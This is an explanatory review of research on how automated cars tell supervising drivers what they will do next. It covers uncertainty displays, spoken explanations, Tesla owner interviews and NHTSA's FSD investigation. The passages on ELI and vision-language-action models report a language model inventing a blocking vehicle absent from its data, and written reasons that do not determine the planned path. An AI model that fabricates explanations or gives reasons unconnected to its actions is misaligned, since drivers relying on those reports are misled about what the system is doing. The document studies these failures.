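| Display | Trust in a reliable car | Trust in an unreliable car | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 3.3 | 0.2 |
| Display A | 4.2 | 4.0 | 0.2 |
| Display B | 4.0 | 2.3 | 1.7 |

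Display A makes people trust both cars more without helping them tell one from the other, while Display B helps them recognise the car that needs closer supervision. An experiment with only the reliable car would nevertheless favour Display A.

In the 2022 experiment, every participant saw the same drive and only the display varied. Those who saw the prediction layer rated the car's recognition of pedestrians at 4.51 out of 7, against 5.65 for those who did not. Colley and colleagues conclude that people had overestimated the technology until the display revealed its imperfections. That is plausible, because the graphics contained real errors. But people may also have blamed the car for a distracting display, so the experiment cannot show that the lower rating was more accurate.

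Research on other machines suggests that a machine's reliability can affect how much people trust it. Akash and colleagues cite studies of robots in which only the robot's reliability influenced trust, though the researchers also noted the limits of asking people how much they trust something. In cars, a transparent display may weaken this effect. According to Colley and colleagues, Kraus et al. found that high transparency can prevent trust from falling after a malfunction. This is helpful if the malfunction was rare and the driver now understands it, but if the same fault is likely to return, the driver needs to trust the car less.

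Uncertainty displays can lower drivers' trust when the system is performing poorly, but only if the software's estimate of its own reliability is sound. If the software fails without detecting it, the display may show the path into the next lane in the blue that indicates high confidence, even with a motorcycle there. A driver who has learned to check only when the line turns red would let the lane change go ahead. The display can also be wrong about the road, as in complaints to NHTSA that Tesla's screen showed the wrong state of a traffic light.

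## Experiments on spoken and written explanations

A spoken or written message can announce the car's next move and give a reason for it, but the reason may be wrong. Researchers have tested what the car should say and when, though mostly with drivers who were steering themselves or people who had nothing to supervise.

### What the car is doing and why

*Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014) compared three spoken messages with no message. Sixty-four students drove a simulator at Stanford University along 12 kilometres of city, suburban and motorway road. They steered and controlled the speed themselves, but the car braked automatically in emergencies, such as when a pedestrian stepped into the road. One group heard what the car was doing ("Car is braking"), another heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), a third heard both ("Car is braking due to obstacle ahead") and a fourth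 heard nothing.

Drivers who heard only what the car was doing strayed over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for drivers who also heard why. Among drivers who did not hear that the car was braking, hearing the reason made no difference. Koo and colleagues suggest that hearing "Car is braking" makes drivers feel that the car is in charge, so they become passive even about the steering, which the car did not control.

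The finding is less secure than it looks. Koo and colleagues recorded six measures of driving, including collisions and missed stop signs, and only the excursions differed significantly. Their test statistic (F = 6.92) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.011, which is above the threshold of 0.0083 that would apply after correcting for six measures. The drivers were also all under 30, and the researchers acknowledge that Nissan supported the work.

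Drivers accepted the system more when they heard the reason. But Koo and colleagues report that the combined message made drivers feel worst, even though those who heard it steered best. The feeling scores are confusing, because the researchers say a higher score means a more positive feeling, yet give the higher average (15.57, against 11.75) to the drivers they describe as feeling least positive.

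The experiment suggests that a message like "Car is braking", which announces an action without explaining it, can do harm if it leads drivers to leave the situation to the car. A Level 2 driver who hears "Changing left" might relax in the same way. However, the automatic braking in the simulator responded to real hazards, so the drivers had no bad manoeuvre to stop. The result gives carmakers a reason to add an explanation, but it does not show that drivers who hear one catch more errors.

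A longer message also uses up the time it is meant to provide. Suppose the voice speaks 150 words a minute and begins three seconds before the car moves sideways, and the car then takes 1.5 seconds to reach the lane line. If the driver starts a 2.5-second response only when the voice stops, the margins are:

| Message | Speaking time | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| "Changing left" | 0.8 s | +1.2 s |
| "Changing left, slow lorry ahead" | 2.0 s | 0 s |
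| "Changing to the left lane because there is a slow lorry ahead" | 4.8 s | −2.8 s |

Drivers can of course respond before the sentence ends if the action comes first.

### Before the manoeuvre or after it

In *Look Who's Talking Now*, Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019) tested how the timing of an automated car's explanations affects the people inside. Thirty-two people sat in a simulated car that needed no supervision, and each experienced four versions: the car explained its action beforehand, explained it afterwards, asked for permission after explaining, or said nothing. Participants trusted the car more and preferred it more strongly when it explained beforehand, but their anxiety and mental workload did not differ.

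DBusiness' *Trust in autonomous cars increases when vehicles explain actions before executing* quotes Lionel Robert, one of the researchers, as saying that explanations after the fact "don't seem to do much". That is true of trust, but such explanations may still help people learn. Du and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Körber and others in which participants received explanations of takeover requests after the car had issued them. Trust did not rise significantly, but participants felt they understood the system and its reasons better. An explanation given after a lane change could help the driver predict the next one, though it comes too late for the driver to stop the first.

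Du and colleagues expected that the option to refuse would raise trust and preference the most, and that it would also raise workload because people would have to make decisions. Workload did not increase. However, the participants had no driving task, whereas a Level 2 driver would have to decide while checking the mirrors.

What the car does when the driver doesn't respond matters more to a supervising driver. A car that needs approval stays in its lane, while one that gives the driver only a veto goes ahead with the lane change. Vasquez and colleagues describe a veto interface by Muslim and others, in which the car changed lanes unless the driver objected within a limited time. Requiring approval protects a distracted driver from unwanted overtaking, but it would work badly where the lane is about to end and staying in it is more dangerous.

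### When the car should keep quiet

If a car announces every manoeuvre, people may get annoyed and switch the voice off. *When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) compared a voice that spoke at every event with one that sometimes waited or said nothing. Forty-one people, aged 19 to 30, rode as passengers in a fully automated car in virtual reality. They watched the road, did a task on a phone with regular breaks, or watched a video on the phone without breaks. The researchers, not software, had decided in advance when the selective voice would speak.

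| Average rating, 1 to 7 | Spoke at every event | Spoke selectively |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate | 4.50 | 5.09 |
| Interrupting | 3.71 | 2.14 |
| Trust in the decision to speak or not | 4.95 | 4.96 |
| Useful | 4.51 | 3.71 |

The passengers who were watching the road were the most similar to a Level 2 driver. The selective voice stayed silent for them when the car yielded to a pedestrian and when it met roadworks. In the pedestrian event, the usefulness rating fell from 4.71 to 2.39, while the appropriateness rating hardly changed. Some passengers did not want to hear about things they could see through the windscreen. Others had treated the voice as evidence that the car had noticed the pedestrian, and one said that silence removed that evidence.

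A supervising driver needs evidence of what the software has detected more than a passenger does. If the voice often stays silent about pedestrians that the software has detected, the driver cannot tell those silences from a failure that gives no warning. The selective voice also sometimes waited 20 seconds to deliver a message. That delay is fine for news of a later arrival time but too long for a lane change, which would be over by then.

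Passengers who already trusted automated vehicles viewed the selective voice much more favourably (r = 0.79 for appropriateness). A car that adapts its speech to each driver's preferences might therefore give the least information to the drivers who trust it most, including those who trust it too much.

Adding more speech may also stop helping after a point. Colley, Aescht and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Auditory Information for People With Visual Impairments*, showed videos of a fully automated ride to 35 people, 12 of whom had a visual impairment. The simplest version used sounds for safety-related events only, the next added information about manoeuvres and the route, and the fullest also described sights and the destination. Trust was higher when the car gave more than the minimum, but the gains seemed to level off at the middle version. This is consistent with the idea that people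 value hearing about the car's manoeuvres more than commentary, though the middle version also included changes to the route and arrival time.

### A voice that is sometimes wrong

The voice in these experiments gave accurate information, but Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023) varied the accuracy in *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*. Thirty people sat in a simulated Level 3 car while a small humanoid robot described events and asked them to take over when, for example, the car came to roadworks or fog. Everything the robot said was accurate for half of the participants, while one in three pieces of information was wrong for the rest.

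Each of the 30 participants took two drives. In the first, a robot gave the action and the reason together. In the second, another robot gave only the action or event, and participants could ask for more, but nine never did.

People with the inaccurate robot took 2.45 seconds to take over after the request, compared with 1.54 seconds for those with the accurate one (p = 0.037). At 100 km/h, a car travels about 25 metres in the extra time. Taylor and colleagues suggest that people who had heard false information spent longer checking the road before acting. The two groups' ratings of trust did not differ significantly. With only 15 people in each group, the questionnaire could have missed a moderate difference, but the result is another reason to measure drivers' behaviour as well as their questionnaire answers.

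The robot's accuracy also affected whether people obeyed the request, but only in the drive where they had to ask for reasons (p = 0.035). Taylor and colleagues conclude that the full explanations kept people from adjusting their trust to an unreliable robot. If so, a fluent reason can make a false message more persuasive. But the evidence is weak, because people ignored only nine of 240 requests. Everyone also had the full explanations first, so by the second drive, those with the inaccurate robot had had more time to learn that it made mistakes.

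A slower response was not necessarily worse, since a supervising driver who doubts a spoken message should look at the road first. But the delay is dangerous when the message is correct and urgent, so inaccurate explanations can make accurate ones less useful.

### Explanations that reveal mistakes

A specific explanation gives the driver more to check than a vague one. "Stopping because cyclist is crossing my lane" can be wrong in a way that "stopping because road user is crossing my lane" cannot, if the person crossing is on foot. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *A Transparency Paradox?*, studied how passengers react to this. Thirty-nine people took three short rides in virtual reality in a car that needed no supervision. In one ride the voice used general words such as "vehicle" and "traffic sign", which hid any errors of perception. In the other two it was specific, and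 either one of 22 explanations or 12 of 24 contained an error. The ratings are averages on a seven-point scale:

| Explanations | Felt safe | Felt anxious | Felt like taking over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 |
| Specific, 12 of 24 wrong | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 |

Passengers felt less safe and more anxious when half the explanations were wrong than when almost all were right. Omeiza and colleagues write in their summary that vague explanations lowered feelings of safety, but they found no significant difference in perceived safety between the vague version and either specific version. Passengers felt significantly less inclined to take over with vague explanations than with the error-filled ones, so vague wording would remove a reason for a Level 2 driver to intervene.

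The researchers had ensured that the errors never affected the car's driving, so it drove equally well in all three rides. The passengers were in that sense wrong to feel less safe, but they could not know this, and a real car that mistakes pedestrians for cyclists may also mispredict their speed.

Lower trust is the right result if errors in the explanations tend to accompany errors in the driving. In an invented example, one lane change in 100 is unsafe, and the spoken explanation is wrong about the traffic in half of the unsafe lane changes but only 5 per cent of the safe ones. When the driver hears an error, the chance that the lane change is unsafe rises from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent, which justifies more suspicion. If errors were equally common in safe and unsafe lane changes, the chance would stay at 1 per cent and the driver should learn to disregard the errors.

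Drivers therefore need to learn which errors matter. Calling a car a van rarely changes the right manoeuvre, but describing a green traffic light as switched off, as the voice did in one of the rides, could matter a great deal. A maker could omit the vehicle type from the message and still report the state of the light. To find out whether drivers distinguish harmless errors from serious ones, researchers would have to let some perception errors lead to bad manoeuvres.

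### Cars that negotiate

Large language models, which interpret and generate text, allow the driver to answer back. Vasquez and colleagues built ELI, a spoken interface through which driver and car agree on manoeuvres such as lane changes and crossing junctions. It works as follows:

1. The planning software proposes a manoeuvre, and a language model turns the data behind it into a spoken explanation. A tablet shows the planned path and a transcript of the conversation.
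2. The driver has three to five seconds to agree, object or suggest something else.
3. A language model converts the reply into one of a fixed set of messages, and the planning software decides whether the request is safe. The language model never controls the car directly, and an urgent request to stop bypasses it.
4. If the driver says nothing, the car goes ahead. If they still disagree after two rounds of counterproposals, the tablet offers the driver an override button.

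The car decides how long it can wait from an urgency score:

U = max[N(t_reg), N(t_lc), N(t_traj)]

The three times are the times left before the car reaches the next traffic control, such as a stop line, before its lane ends, and before its current planned path runs out. N converts each time into a number that rises linearly from 0, when there is plenty of time, to 1, when there is none to spare. When U reaches 0.9, the car stops waiting and decides for itself. For illustration, if "plenty" means five seconds and "none to spare" means one second, this happens 1.4 seconds before the nearest of these events.

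Twenty-eight people tried ELI in a moving-base simulator and compared it with conventional takeover requests. They settled 202 of the 569 negotiations themselves. The rest ended when time ran out, including 70.9 per cent of those about lane changes. ELI treats this silence as agreement, though the driver could either have checked the traffic and agreed or not have been listening.

When people did respond to a proposed lane change, half did so within 0.28 seconds, which is too little time to hear the proposal and judge the traffic. They may have decided beforehand from the road or the tablet, or timing may have started only after the explanation ended. ELI took 1.45 seconds on average to process what a driver said. Unless the countdown stops as soon as the driver starts to speak, processing uses up nearly half of a three-second window.

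In 17 of ELI's 214 spoken messages, or about 8 per cent, the language model contradicted the data it had received or added details that were not in the data. For instance, when the planning software reported only that a lane change was unavailable, the model sometimes invented a nearby vehicle that was blocking the way. A driver who looks for that vehicle and cannot find it may conclude that the car's sensors are faulty, when only the explanation was wrong. ELI also misinterpreted 14 of 163 spoken commands.

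People took manual control less often with ELI than with takeover requests, and Vasquez and colleagues report that the car left its lane less often and kept larger safety margins. Skin conductance and heart rate suggested that people stayed more alert. But ELI added speech, reasons, a display of the planned path and the chance to object all at once, so the comparison cannot show which of these helped. In one test, the car could not detect a fire engine behind a stopped vehicle. The negotiation figures combine cases like this with routine ones, so they do not show how many drivers prevented an error.

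*Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) reviews research on conversational driving agents and concludes that nobody has yet established whether dialogue improves takeovers. A driver who replies "I'm ready" may understand the situation or may merely be cooperating. Plausible wording can change a driver's confidence without changing how well the car drives. Feng also raises the untested possibility that good route advice could lead people to trust the same voice about driving. Questions also take time, so a car that asks whether the driver has seen the roadworks should have a safe plan for the seconds before the driver answers.

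### Does the stated reason determine the steering?

ELI's planning software chose the manoeuvre and a separate language model described it. In newer designs, called vision-language-action models, one system takes in camera images and produces both a written reason and a planned path. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that the text may explain the action after the fact without having determined it, so it may not give the driver the system's own reasoning.

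*CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports a direct test of whether a driving model's reasoning guides the car. Researchers kept the road scene the same and replaced the model's reasoning with texts that called for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration. The car's paths were nearly identical whenever the model still had either the camera images or the record of the car's recent movement. In Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model from the chip maker Nvidia, the text had no measurable influence under any condition. In another model, OpenREAD, it had a small effect once the researchers removed the images.

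Alpamayo-1.5 ignored the text even without the cameras. The results with the cameras on could have a simple explanation, since a sensible model should ignore an order to brake hard on an empty road and might still use reasons that fit the scene. This explains the result without cameras less well. *CausalDriveBench* concludes that these models produce their reasons alongside the path and do not derive the path from them.

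*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) describes a test that avoids the objection by changing the scene instead. If the model's explanation for slowing is a pedestrian, researchers remove the pedestrian from the image and run the model again. If the pedestrian was the reason, both the explanation and the path should change. If only the explanation changes, the car was slowing for something else.

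A model can also detect a hazard and fail to act on it. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) distinguishes between whether a model has registered a hazard and whether the hazard affects the car's path. It cites earlier work in which planning software barely changed its output when researchers badly corrupted the camera images, but responded strongly to changes in the car's own speed. A supervising driver who is told "Motorcycle on the left" would normally expect the car to stay in its lane. If detection and steering are only loosely connected, the car could announce the motorcycle and pull out anyway.

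Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, study how to check during the drive whether a car's stated reasoning agrees with its planned path. Such a check could detect when a car says it will yield but plans to accelerate. It would miss a false reason that happens to fit the path, such as "slowing for the lorry" when the car is slowing because the software misread a speed limit sign.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes rewards that encourage agreement during training. One of them is

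r = tanh(α × [log p(path | scene, reason) − log p(path | scene)])

where p is the probability that the model assigns to its own path and α sets the strength of the effect. If the written reason doubles that probability and α is 1, the reward is 0.6. If the reason makes no difference, the reward is zero. The model thus learns to write reasons that make its path more likely, but this reward does not depend on whether the path is a good one. A model that consistently misses motorcycles could still score well.

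*Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) starts from conventional planning software whose internal steps can be inspected. The software records which rules applied, which paths it considered and how it scored them, and the researchers turn this record into text for training a vision-language-action model. The training examples therefore state what determined each path. This does not establish that the trained model steers for the reasons it writes, but the tests that alter the text or the scene could help to determine whether it does.

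Until such tests succeed, makers can at least have the car announce each manoeuvre directly from the planned path. If the path leads into the left lane, the car can say "Changing left", whatever reason the model generates, and the driver can check this against the road. If the car then adds "slow lorry ahead", the driver can check that there is a lorry, but not that it is the reason for the lane change.

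## Interviews with drivers of systems on the road

Between February and June 2022, researchers at Delft University of Technology interviewed 103 people who supervised automated Teslas on public roads. Most used Autopilot, mainly on motorways, and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, a test version that also chose lanes and turned at junctions in towns, both Level 2 systems. The interviewer did not ask whether the car should announce its manoeuvres, so the evidence on this comes from answers to broader questions about safety, trust and use.

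### Four papers from one set of interviews

Four papers use these interviews for different purposes. *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025) looks for signs of tracking and tracing. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (Nordhoff and De Winter, 2023) analyses why drivers switched the systems off and why the systems switched themselves off. *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2024) compares what the car did with what drivers wanted. *I will raise my hand and say ‘I over-trust Autopilot’* (Nordhoff and Hagenzieker, 2024) examines what made people trust the systems and feel safe. Because the same people supplied all the answers, agreement between the papers is not independent confirmation.

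The researchers found participants through Tesla groups on social media and through referrals. Ninety-one per cent were men, the average age was about 43, and 30 per cent were engineers. They had used FSD Beta for eight months on average and Autopilot for 27. Tesla had selected the FSD Beta users partly by their safety scores, and had warned them by email that the system "may do the wrong thing at the worst time". These drivers probably watch the car more closely and tolerate more surprises than ordinary buyers do.

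Participants spoke from memory, in video calls lasting 78 minutes on average, and the researchers collected no data from the cars. The interviews therefore cannot establish how often an event happened or whether a crash would have followed. Some drivers may also have described themselves as more careful than they were.

The results cover one maker's software as it was in 2022. The IIHS survey covered owners of four makes but did not test whether they could predict the car's next move.

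### Tracking and tracing as interview codes

Suryana and colleagues assessed tracking by searching the transcripts for mentions of four safety features: automatic emergency braking, collision warnings, blind-spot monitoring and lane departure avoidance. For each mention, they checked whether the feature had worked as Tesla describes it and whether the driver had felt safe or expressed trust. If both were true, the feature had met the expectations of the maker and the driver.

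Blind-spot monitoring and lane departure avoidance worked as Tesla intended and satisfied the driver in more than 80 per cent of mentions. Emergency braking and collision warnings had mixed results. The researchers' summary lists 14 typical situations. The feature met both criteria in five of them and neither in six. In the other three, it worked as Tesla intended but the driver disliked what it did.

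In several of the failures, the car behaved unpredictably. Drivers described "phantom braking", in which the car brakes hard with no obstacle in sight. One driver's car braked sharply for a vehicle turning across the road about 200 metres ahead, although the driver could see that the vehicle would be out of the way in time. The researchers judged that the system had worked as intended, but the driver worried about being hit from behind. Another driver's car stayed in a lane that became a turning lane and then drove straight on.

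These codes relate to intent only indirectly. Emergency braking intervenes momentarily and the warnings do not steer or brake, so the search did not cover most planned lane changes and turns. The comments on blind-spot monitoring are more closely related to intent because they concern the screen. One driver constantly compared the vehicles on the screen with those on the road and estimated that the screen was about 95 per cent accurate. But the screen showed what the car had detected, and the driver did not mention the car's planned path.

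For tracing, Suryana and colleagues examined whether drivers knew that they had to stay alert and keep their hands on the wheel, could correct the car, and accepted responsibility. They counted the drivers who mentioned each theme:

| Requirement | What drivers said | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Hands on the wheel | Both hands | 39 |
| | One hand | 13 |
| | Depends on the system in use | 16 |
| Staying alert | Watch the surroundings | 17 |
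| | Less alert on motorways | 7 |
| | Depends on the system in use | 26 |
| Ready to correct the car | Hands ready at the wheel | 19 |
| | Foot ready at the pedals | 10 |
| | Depends on the system in use | 28 |
| Responsibility | Accept control and responsibility | 19 |

The same driver can appear in several rows, and a driver who did not mention a theme may still have agreed with it. Drivers whose answers depended on the system generally watched FSD Beta more closely than Autopilot.

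Tracing requires drivers to understand what the system can do, but these codes only test whether they know and follow Tesla's instructions. A driver who holds the wheel, watches the road and accepts the blame would satisfy every code without knowing that the car was about to change lanes.

Suryana and colleagues conclude that the two systems do not fully satisfy the conditions of meaningful human control. They cite unreliable features and inconsistent supervision, not a lack of advance notice. They recommend visual or auditory cues that explain why the car warned the driver or braked, which would help drivers understand an action after it has begun.

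### From surprise to avoidance

Nordhoff and De Winter list 37 reasons why drivers switched the systems off or the systems switched themselves off. Each reason was mentioned at least five times, but they don't give counts to show which were most common. Many of the reasons, such as tiredness, heavy rain or wanting to enjoy the driving, have nothing to do with knowing what the car was about to do.

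One driver's account closely resembles the earlier overtaking example. FSD Beta began an unnecessary lane change as a motorcycle approached fast from behind. The driver complained that the car moved without leaving time to look over the shoulder. The driver checked anyway, saw the motorcycle in the mirror and took over. While using the system, the driver felt unable to look away from the road for even half a second.

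Other drivers described a similar sequence, in which the car did something unexpected, the driver lost confidence and intervened, and the driver then avoided the system or watched it more closely. On a quiet dual carriageway, FSD Beta moved into the left lane for no apparent reason. The driver steered back, and the car did it again. When it tried a third time, with another car passing, the driver switched the system off. Another driver's car slowed from 80 to about 40 mph when the motorway ahead was clear and there was traffic behind, and the driver did not use the system for about a month. After repeated phantom braking, another driver used the system only when no other cars were nearby.

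The order of events in these accounts is not entirely reliable. Nordhoff and De Winter sometimes joined sentences from different parts of an interview into one quotation, and drivers may have remembered events as tidier than they were. Still, drivers said they stopped using the system for long periods because they had been surprised, and those breaks are hard to explain otherwise.

Some drivers wondered whether they or the car had made the mistake. One had an arm on the armrest when the steering wheel jerked hard enough to bend the driver's wrist. The driver later checked the camera recording for a person in the road and found nothing. Another said that when the car wiggled in its lane for no clear reason, it seemed that the driver had missed a hazard, and that the driver could overcorrect into another car. A short, accurate explanation would help such drivers decide whether to resist the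 car's steering.

The systems also handed back control without explaining why. A driver who worked nights described being on an empty motorway when a red steering wheel symbol appeared with an order to take over immediately. The driver could not tell from this what had gone wrong or whether it would happen again.

Advance notice would have made no difference to many takeovers, because drivers already knew what the car would do and disagreed with it. One driver's car tried to enter a bus lane on every commute. Others took over because the car crossed junctions too slowly or kept too large a gap in a queue. There are no counts for each reason, so it is unclear from the interviews whether disagreement or uncertainty led to more takeovers.

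### Taking over before finding out

Drivers also intervened because they did not know what the car would do and did not want to wait and see. One described turning left through a gap in oncoming traffic. The car might have accelerated through it comfortably, but the driver was "just not willing to find out". Another found that the car braked later than a person would when traffic ahead slowed. This driver was fairly sure the car would stop in time, but braked first about 80 per cent of the time.

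Nordhoff and De Winter point out that some of these interventions may have been unnecessary. Such cases are the strongest argument in the interviews for showing drivers the car's plan. If a display marked where the car planned to stop, the driver could see that it had detected the queue and might let it brake. The driver would first have to trust the display, since a car that plans to stop may still brake too weakly. A driver who always brakes first also never learns what the car would have done, and so has little chance of getting better at predicting it.

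Not knowing what the car would do next was tiring even when nothing went wrong. One driver switched FSD Beta off at the end of a long day to avoid the stress of working out whether it would slow down in the middle of a junction. Passengers were often less tolerant than drivers. One driver's wife refused to travel with the system on because its movements were harsh and came without warning.

### When the car did what the driver wanted

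In their 2024 paper, Suryana and colleagues looked at driving tasks instead of safety features. They searched for passages in which drivers mentioned accelerating, braking, changing lanes or keeping in lane close to words about safety or trust. They then judged whether the car had acted on the driver's reasons. If a driver wanted a smooth lane change, for example, the car had to make one that the driver considered smooth. The table gives the number of passages about safety:

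| Task | Car did what the driver wanted, driver felt safe | Car did not, driver felt safe | Car did not, driver felt unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Braking | 19 | 7 | 21 |
| Changing lanes | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Keeping in lane | 11 | 0 | 3 |

No driver reported feeling unsafe in any passage where the car had done what the driver wanted. The car had acted on the driver's reasons in 22 of the 24 passages where drivers expressed trust, but in only one of the ten where they expressed a lack of trust.

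This link partly results from the method. The researchers judged both the car's behaviour and the driver's feelings from the same few sentences, and a driver who calls the braking unsafe has almost said that they did not want the car to brake that way. Some of the judgements are also debatable. The researchers counted four lane changes as going against the driver's reasons, but one of these came from a driver who liked that the car kept its indicator on throughout, when people often let it blink only a couple of times.

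In 13 of the 50 passages where the car did not act on the driver's reasons, the driver felt safe anyway. Some felt safe because they could easily take over, such as a driver who kept a foot on the accelerator to override sudden braking. Others assumed that the car's decision was better than their own. One said the car had moved into a lane that looked no faster, but that the move turned out to be right about ten seconds later. After enough such experiences, a driver may assume that an unexpected manoeuvre is right and let it go ahead.

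Drivers may also feel able to take over when they cannot. Suryana and colleagues cite a 2023 simulator study by Paula and others in which 78 per cent of drivers could not override phantom braking.

One driver's account in the 2024 paper comes close to a test of an intent message. The driver had distrusted Autopilot because it often got into the wrong lane. On a later trip, which the driver called the smoothest they had ever taken, the car proposed each lane change and the driver confirmed it. Suryana and colleagues credit the transparency of knowing where the car was about to go and having the chance to confirm it. But the driver said their confidence in the lane changes had already grown by then. The confirmation step also gave the driver authority as well as information, so it is unclear from this account which of the two mattered.

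### Learning the car's habits

Many drivers learned to predict the car without any message. One driver was waiting to turn right while a woman stood at the crossing. The driver expected the car to drive at her when the light changed, and it did begin to turn towards her. Another knew that the map was wrong at a motorway bend, and switched Autopilot off before the bend and on again after it. Drivers who tested each software update on the same roads knew which junctions the car would handle badly.

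These accounts weaken the claim that drivers can recognise an error in time only if the car shows them its plan. When a car repeats an error at a familiar place, an experienced driver may expect it earlier than any display could show it, because the driver knows about the problem before the software has planned the manoeuvre.

But new owners lack such knowledge, and experienced drivers have it only for roads they know. One driver used FSD Beta almost constantly near home, but would leave it off for the first few days in a new city. Software updates can also make this knowledge out of date. Drivers told Nordhoff and Hagenzieker that updates fixed some faults and introduced others, and that release notes helped them keep up.

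Nordhoff and Hagenzieker counted how often words about different topics appeared near words about trust and safety. Words about predictability appeared near words for feeling unsafe 68 times and near words for feeling safe 46 times. For words about explanation, the figures were 180 and 132. None of the other seven topics concerning the automation came up more often near words for feeling unsafe than near words for feeling safe, which suggests that drivers mostly mentioned predictability and explanation when these were missing.

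The counts are crude. The search words for predictability included "smooth" and "accurate", and those for explanation included "why". Because "why" also appears in the interview question about feeling safe, some matches may come from participants reading the question aloud.

One driver said that trust and a feeling of safety came mostly from knowing what to expect and then seeing the car do it. Another said they would have felt safer if they had known why the car made certain decisions. Several valued seeing on the screen what the car had detected, but participants also found the graphics visually demanding and distracting.

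### When trust outruns the system

Autopilot was more predictable than FSD Beta, and 93 per cent of participants trusted it. Only 42 per cent trusted FSD Beta, and 36 per cent distrusted it. Three-quarters agreed that Autopilot had no safety issues, despite the many accounts of phantom braking.

This trust affected how people supervised the system. One driver felt safe enough to look away from the road for a couple of minutes. Another took both hands off the wheel before looking away, to avoid steering by accident. Seventy-nine per cent of participants knew that Autopilot did not make the car autonomous, and 90 per cent knew that it required hands on the wheel. Nordhoff and Hagenzieker conclude that understanding the system correctly did not prevent drivers from misusing it.

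By seeing the car behave consistently, drivers learned both to predict it and to stop checking it. One participant said that Autopilot had gained trust through its consistency, "rightly or wrongly". Drivers using FSD Beta, by contrast, said they were always ready to take over because they expected mistakes. If messages about what the car is about to do made such a system feel predictable, its drivers might become less watchful. The interviews cannot settle this, because drivers used Autopilot mainly on motorways and FSD Beta often in towns, where there is more to watch for in any case.

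Drivers also have to notice a message. One participant had written an entire email while driving a Tesla Model X, which had no camera watching the driver. The participant said this was impossible in a Model 3, where a camera checks whether the driver is paying attention.

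## Defect investigations and crash reports

NHTSA can require a car maker to hand over vehicle logs, videos and recordings of the centre screen, whereas the Delft interviewers had to rely on drivers' memories. In October 2025, the agency opened an investigation into Tesla's FSD, and it treats a lack of notice about the car's next move as part of a possible safety defect.

### Red lights and opposing lanes

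The investigation, PE25012, covers an estimated 2,882,566 Teslas with FSD (Supervised) or the earlier Beta version. According to NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), the agency began with 58 reports. Forty-four were complaints, and the other 14 were media reports and crash reports that Tesla had filed under a standing federal order. The 58 reports described 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths.

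NHTSA sorted most of them by what the car had reportedly done:

| Reported behaviour | Complaints | Tesla's crash reports | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran a red light, did not stop fully, or showed the wrong signal on the screen | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entered an opposing lane, crossed a double yellow line or tried to turn the wrong way into a road | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Went straight on from a turning lane, or turned from a lane for going straight on | 6 | 4 | 1 |

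The same report can appear in more than one row. In all six of Tesla's reports about red lights, the car crashed in the junction, and four of these crashes caused injuries.

Some of the cars appear to have stopped at the red light and then driven into the junction. This error is hard to anticipate, because a driver who sees the car stop has good reason to think it has recognised the light. Some complainants said FSD had not warned them of what it was about to do. When cars moved into opposing lanes, some drivers seem to have had little notice or opportunity to intervene.

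Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested to NHTSA that the fault might be repeatable. Tesla has since acted to fix the problem there. Drivers who used the junction every day might have learned to expect the error, as some of the Delft participants did on their own routes, but a visitor could not have.

Because the driver remains responsible, including for obeying traffic law, NHTSA focuses on whether some of FSD's actions "forestall the driver's supervision when they are unexpectedly performed". The agency is therefore investigating, for FSD alone, the claim that drivers cannot supervise a manoeuvre unless they know about it in time.

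### Accurate, conspicuous and timely

On 3 December 2025, NHTSA sent Tesla a list of questions (*Information Request ID PE25012-01*, 2025). By then the agency had 80 reports: 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from Tesla and four media reports. This was a 38 per cent rise from the earlier 58, although Electrek (2026) described it as a 60 per cent jump. News of the investigation may have prompted more owners to complain, so the increase does not show that the errors had become more common.

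NHTSA defines the alleged defect in two parts, joined by "or". The first is a response to traffic signals, signs or lane markings that may break traffic law. The second is a failure to give the driver "accurate, conspicuous, and timely, or otherwise adequate" indications or warnings of the system's intended driving responses. A missing indication could therefore count as a defect by itself. But the four examples NHTSA gives are all violations or attempted violations, so it is unclear whether a lawful lane change without notice would qualify.

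The three criteria are meant to let the driver supervise safely and intervene when necessary. NHTSA sets no figures for them, such as a minimum number of seconds, but driving examples show what each one involves.

An indication is accurate if it matches what the car is going to do. A line on the screen that ends at the stop line is inaccurate if the software plans to drive through the junction. If the software mistakes a red traffic light for green and the screen shows green, the picture is wrong about the road but correctly shows what the software has detected. A driver who compares it with the real light has reason to brake. A correct red light on the screen would falsely reassure the driver if the car was about to drive on anyway.

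An indication is conspicuous if a driver who is supervising properly will notice it. Suppose the car is turning left and the centre screen shows its path bending into the wrong side of the road. Even if the screen shows the path accurately and early, a driver watching the oncoming traffic may not see it without a sound or light that draws attention to the screen.

A timely indication leaves the driver enough time to respond. Suppose a car approaches a red light at 50 km/h and would normally brake at a gentle 2.5 m/s². It should start braking about 39 metres before the stop line. If the driver waits until then to see whether it brakes, takes 2.5 seconds to respond and then brakes hard at 7 m/s², the car will stop about 10 metres past the line. To stop at the line, the driver would have to know at least 3.5 seconds before the car got there that it was not going to stop.

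### Comparing the plan with the screen

For every incident with a confirmed or alleged crash, NHTSA asked Tesla for a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first traffic violation. Each timeline has to include:

- how the software classified the signals, signs and lane markings, whether it was right, and whether its reading conflicted with the map;
- what the car showed the driver about those signals and markings;
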